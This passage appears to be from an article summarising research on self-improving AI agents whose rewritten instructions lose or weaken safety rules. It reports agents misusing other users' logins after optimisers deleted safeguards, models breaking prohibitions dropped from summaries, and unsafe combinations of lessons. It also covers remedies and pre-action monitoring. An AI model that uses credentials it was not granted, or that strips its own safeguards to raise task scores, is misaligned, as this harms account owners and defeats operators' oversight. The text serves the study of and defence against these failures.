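The hidden loss caused harm when So and colleagues gave the resulting instructions to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. The table shows the share of 40 trap-task runs in which the agent misused another user's login.

| Safeguards left | Margin with DeepSeek | Misuse with DeepSeek | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Owner labels and general rule | 1 | 0% | 0% |
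| Owner labels | 1 | 0% | 22.5% |
| Matching rule and general rule | 1 | 0% | 35% |
| Matching rule | 1 | 2.5% | 57.5% |
| None | 0 | 47.5% | 60% |

A gate that checked every trap task in every batch for new harm accepted three deletions in a row, leaving one agent with only the matching rule. Under Qwen, that rule was hardly better than no safeguards. Qwen relied mainly on the owner labels, which DeepSeek could do without. The margin is a coarse measure, since agents with a margin of 1 ranged from 0% to 57.5%.

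Few companies would choose Qwen3-30B for this work, because it solved only about 5% of the ordinary AppWorld tasks. When the same agent ran on two stronger models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, it misused logins in at most 5% of runs. However, a user may not notice when a weaker model takes over part of a job. InfoQ (2026) reported complaints on Reddit that the coding agent Claude Code delegates tasks to the cheaper Haiku model more often than users expect, which users can see only in detailed logs.

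These experiments can't show how often working agents lose safeguards this way. About 96% of the loops included deliberately proposed deletions, and each environment had one kind of simulated harm. A safeguard also matters less when the model already behaves safely. On customer-service tasks, deleting the rules about checking identity and confirming changes made almost no difference to DeepSeek, which still asked for confirmation before every change.

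The researchers also registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, and the rest held in part or could not be scored. Of the 14 tests behind the main claims, seven held. Of the other seven, three showed a smaller effect than predicted, two showed a larger one, and two found that a gate that checked for harm protected less well than expected. The direction of the main results is therefore better supported than their size.

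### Two remedies and their costs

The first remedy is to protect safety text from edits by restoring its original wording before each test. In four AppWorld loops, So and colleagues tried this while letting a model rewrite everything else. The final agents solved an average of 72.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% for the original instructions. They did no harm under DeepSeek and misused logins in 1.9% of runs under Qwen.

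In the three-step version of OpsSim, protecting only the rule to ask the owner kept all six agents safe. They solved about 95% of ordinary tasks, five percentage points less than agents from the greedy gate. But the gate deleted safeguards around that rule that hurt performance, so this approach can leave a safe agent with no backup if the rule fails. The operator also has to know which text to protect.

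The second remedy is to test the agent with each safeguard removed in turn and accept an edit only if the agent stays safe every time. In AppWorld, this kept all six agents protected with no loss of task success. Their average misuse under Qwen was 4%, compared with 48% for agents from the greedy gate. The tests took 30 runs per safeguard, or 1,228 runs over the six loops.

In three-step OpsSim, the second remedy lowered success to about 65%, which was 35 points below the greedy gate but still more than twice the rate with all four safeguards. Thirty runs can also be too few to detect a harmful version, since one that does harm 10% of the time has an 18% chance of passing. The method checks whether the safeguards work as a set, so it can miss a wording change that weakens one of them. In all three loops where a model rewrote the text freely, this gate let the matching rule weaken.

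Giving the agent enough time to run its checks may take fewer resources than either remedy. In OpsSim, one extra step removed most of the reward for deleting safeguards, though some agents still lost safeguards by chance.

Aircraft designers face a similar problem with latent failures, which nobody detects when they occur. The US aviation regulator's rule for large aircraft, *System Safety Assessments* (FAA, 2024), requires manufacturers to limit the chance of a catastrophe caused by two failures if either could stay hidden for more than one flight. They must also add any necessary maintenance tasks to the aircraft's instructions. An operator could likewise schedule tests of each safeguard, since ordinary use won't reveal whether a backup still works.

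### When the added text does the harm

New text can work against existing rules even when those rules are protected. In AppWorld, So and colleagues ran the prompt optimizer GEPA three times and scored it only on task success. All three final versions kept the login rules word for word and caused no harm with DeepSeek. But in two of them, GEPA had turned the notes into instructions to log in with the stored details. Qwen misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one of these versions and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with none of 80 with the original. These cases show that the problem can occur, but they are too few to show how common it is.

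*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found that harmless advice about carrying out a task can override safety constraints in a sensitive situation. An ordinary safety test can detect this loss of safety unless another safeguard hides it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), attacks on a coding agent succeeded 0.6% of the time before it accumulated memory and 20.6% afterwards.

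Two additions that are each safe can also be dangerous together. For example, one might add a person to a group that may use the company's bank accounts, while the other stores the details of an account that the person should not reach. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, found 43 pairs of updates that were unsafe only in combination, and 18 sets of three that were unsafe even though every update and every pair within them was safe.

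On one set of banking tasks, 22 of 157 eligible pairs of lessons failed, compared with 19 of 1,243 on a broader set, so the failure rate depends heavily on the setting. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since IBM's 191 lessons would form 18,145 pairs. The researchers instead check the combinations that a task brings into use, just before the agent acts. This reduced the failure rate to at most 1.27% and required checks on 20% to 34% of actions. Monitoring can therefore catch many of these failures if it happens before the agent acts rather than afterward.

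### Lessons that replace or shorten instructions

Operators have good reasons to shorten an agent's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Claude Code's main prompt recently shrank by 80%, and that lists of prohibitions can lower the quality of the latest models' work. He doesn't report that anyone removed safety rules. But when a model does the shortening, prohibitions seem especially likely to disappear.

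*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined the summaries that coding agents write when their working history becomes too long. In 44 real sessions, the summaries dropped 6.2% of users' requirements about what to build, but 36.8% of their instructions about what to leave alone. In separate benchmark tests, two models scored about the same whether they summarized early or late, so the scores did not reveal lost rules. The study doesn't show that losing rules made agents misbehave. On the programming benchmark it checked for cheating, the cheating began before the first summary.

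*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested the consequences more directly by giving seven models a rule and later asking them to do something it prohibited. None broke the rule while it was visible. After the history was summarized, they broke the rule 38% of the time if the summary had dropped it, and never if the summary had kept it. Copying the rule back after each summary prevented all violations and added about 47 tokens. The summaries were deliberately very short, so ordinary ones may lose fewer rules. The test also used temporary histories rather than stored lessons, but a model that merges or condenses a memory could drop prohibitions in the same way.

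A rewrite can weaken a safeguard without deleting it. In the loops where a model edited freely, So and colleagues found that seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check. One proposed rewrite required the agent to check the account after logging in only if it was unsure who owned the login. An agent that has mistaken someone else's login for the right one isn't unsure, so it skips the check. With no other safeguard in place, the new wording allowed misuse in 63% of runs, compared with 38% for the original.

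A lesson that replaces, narrows or condenses an instruction needs evidence that may be unnecessary for a lesson that only adds advice. The operator should compare the old and new text and identify every check or prohibition that is missing or weaker. If a check or prohibition must be removed, the operator should test the agent with each of its other safeguards disabled in turn, using the weakest model that will read the memory, and repeat the tests when the model changes. Automatic pruning needs the same care, because a system that deletes rarely credited entries could remove a warning that prevents harm but leaves no trace in the results.

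Safeguards against the most serious harms should work regardless of the agent's instructions. For example, if the finance system itself blocks a second payment for the same receipt, no lesson can remove that protection.
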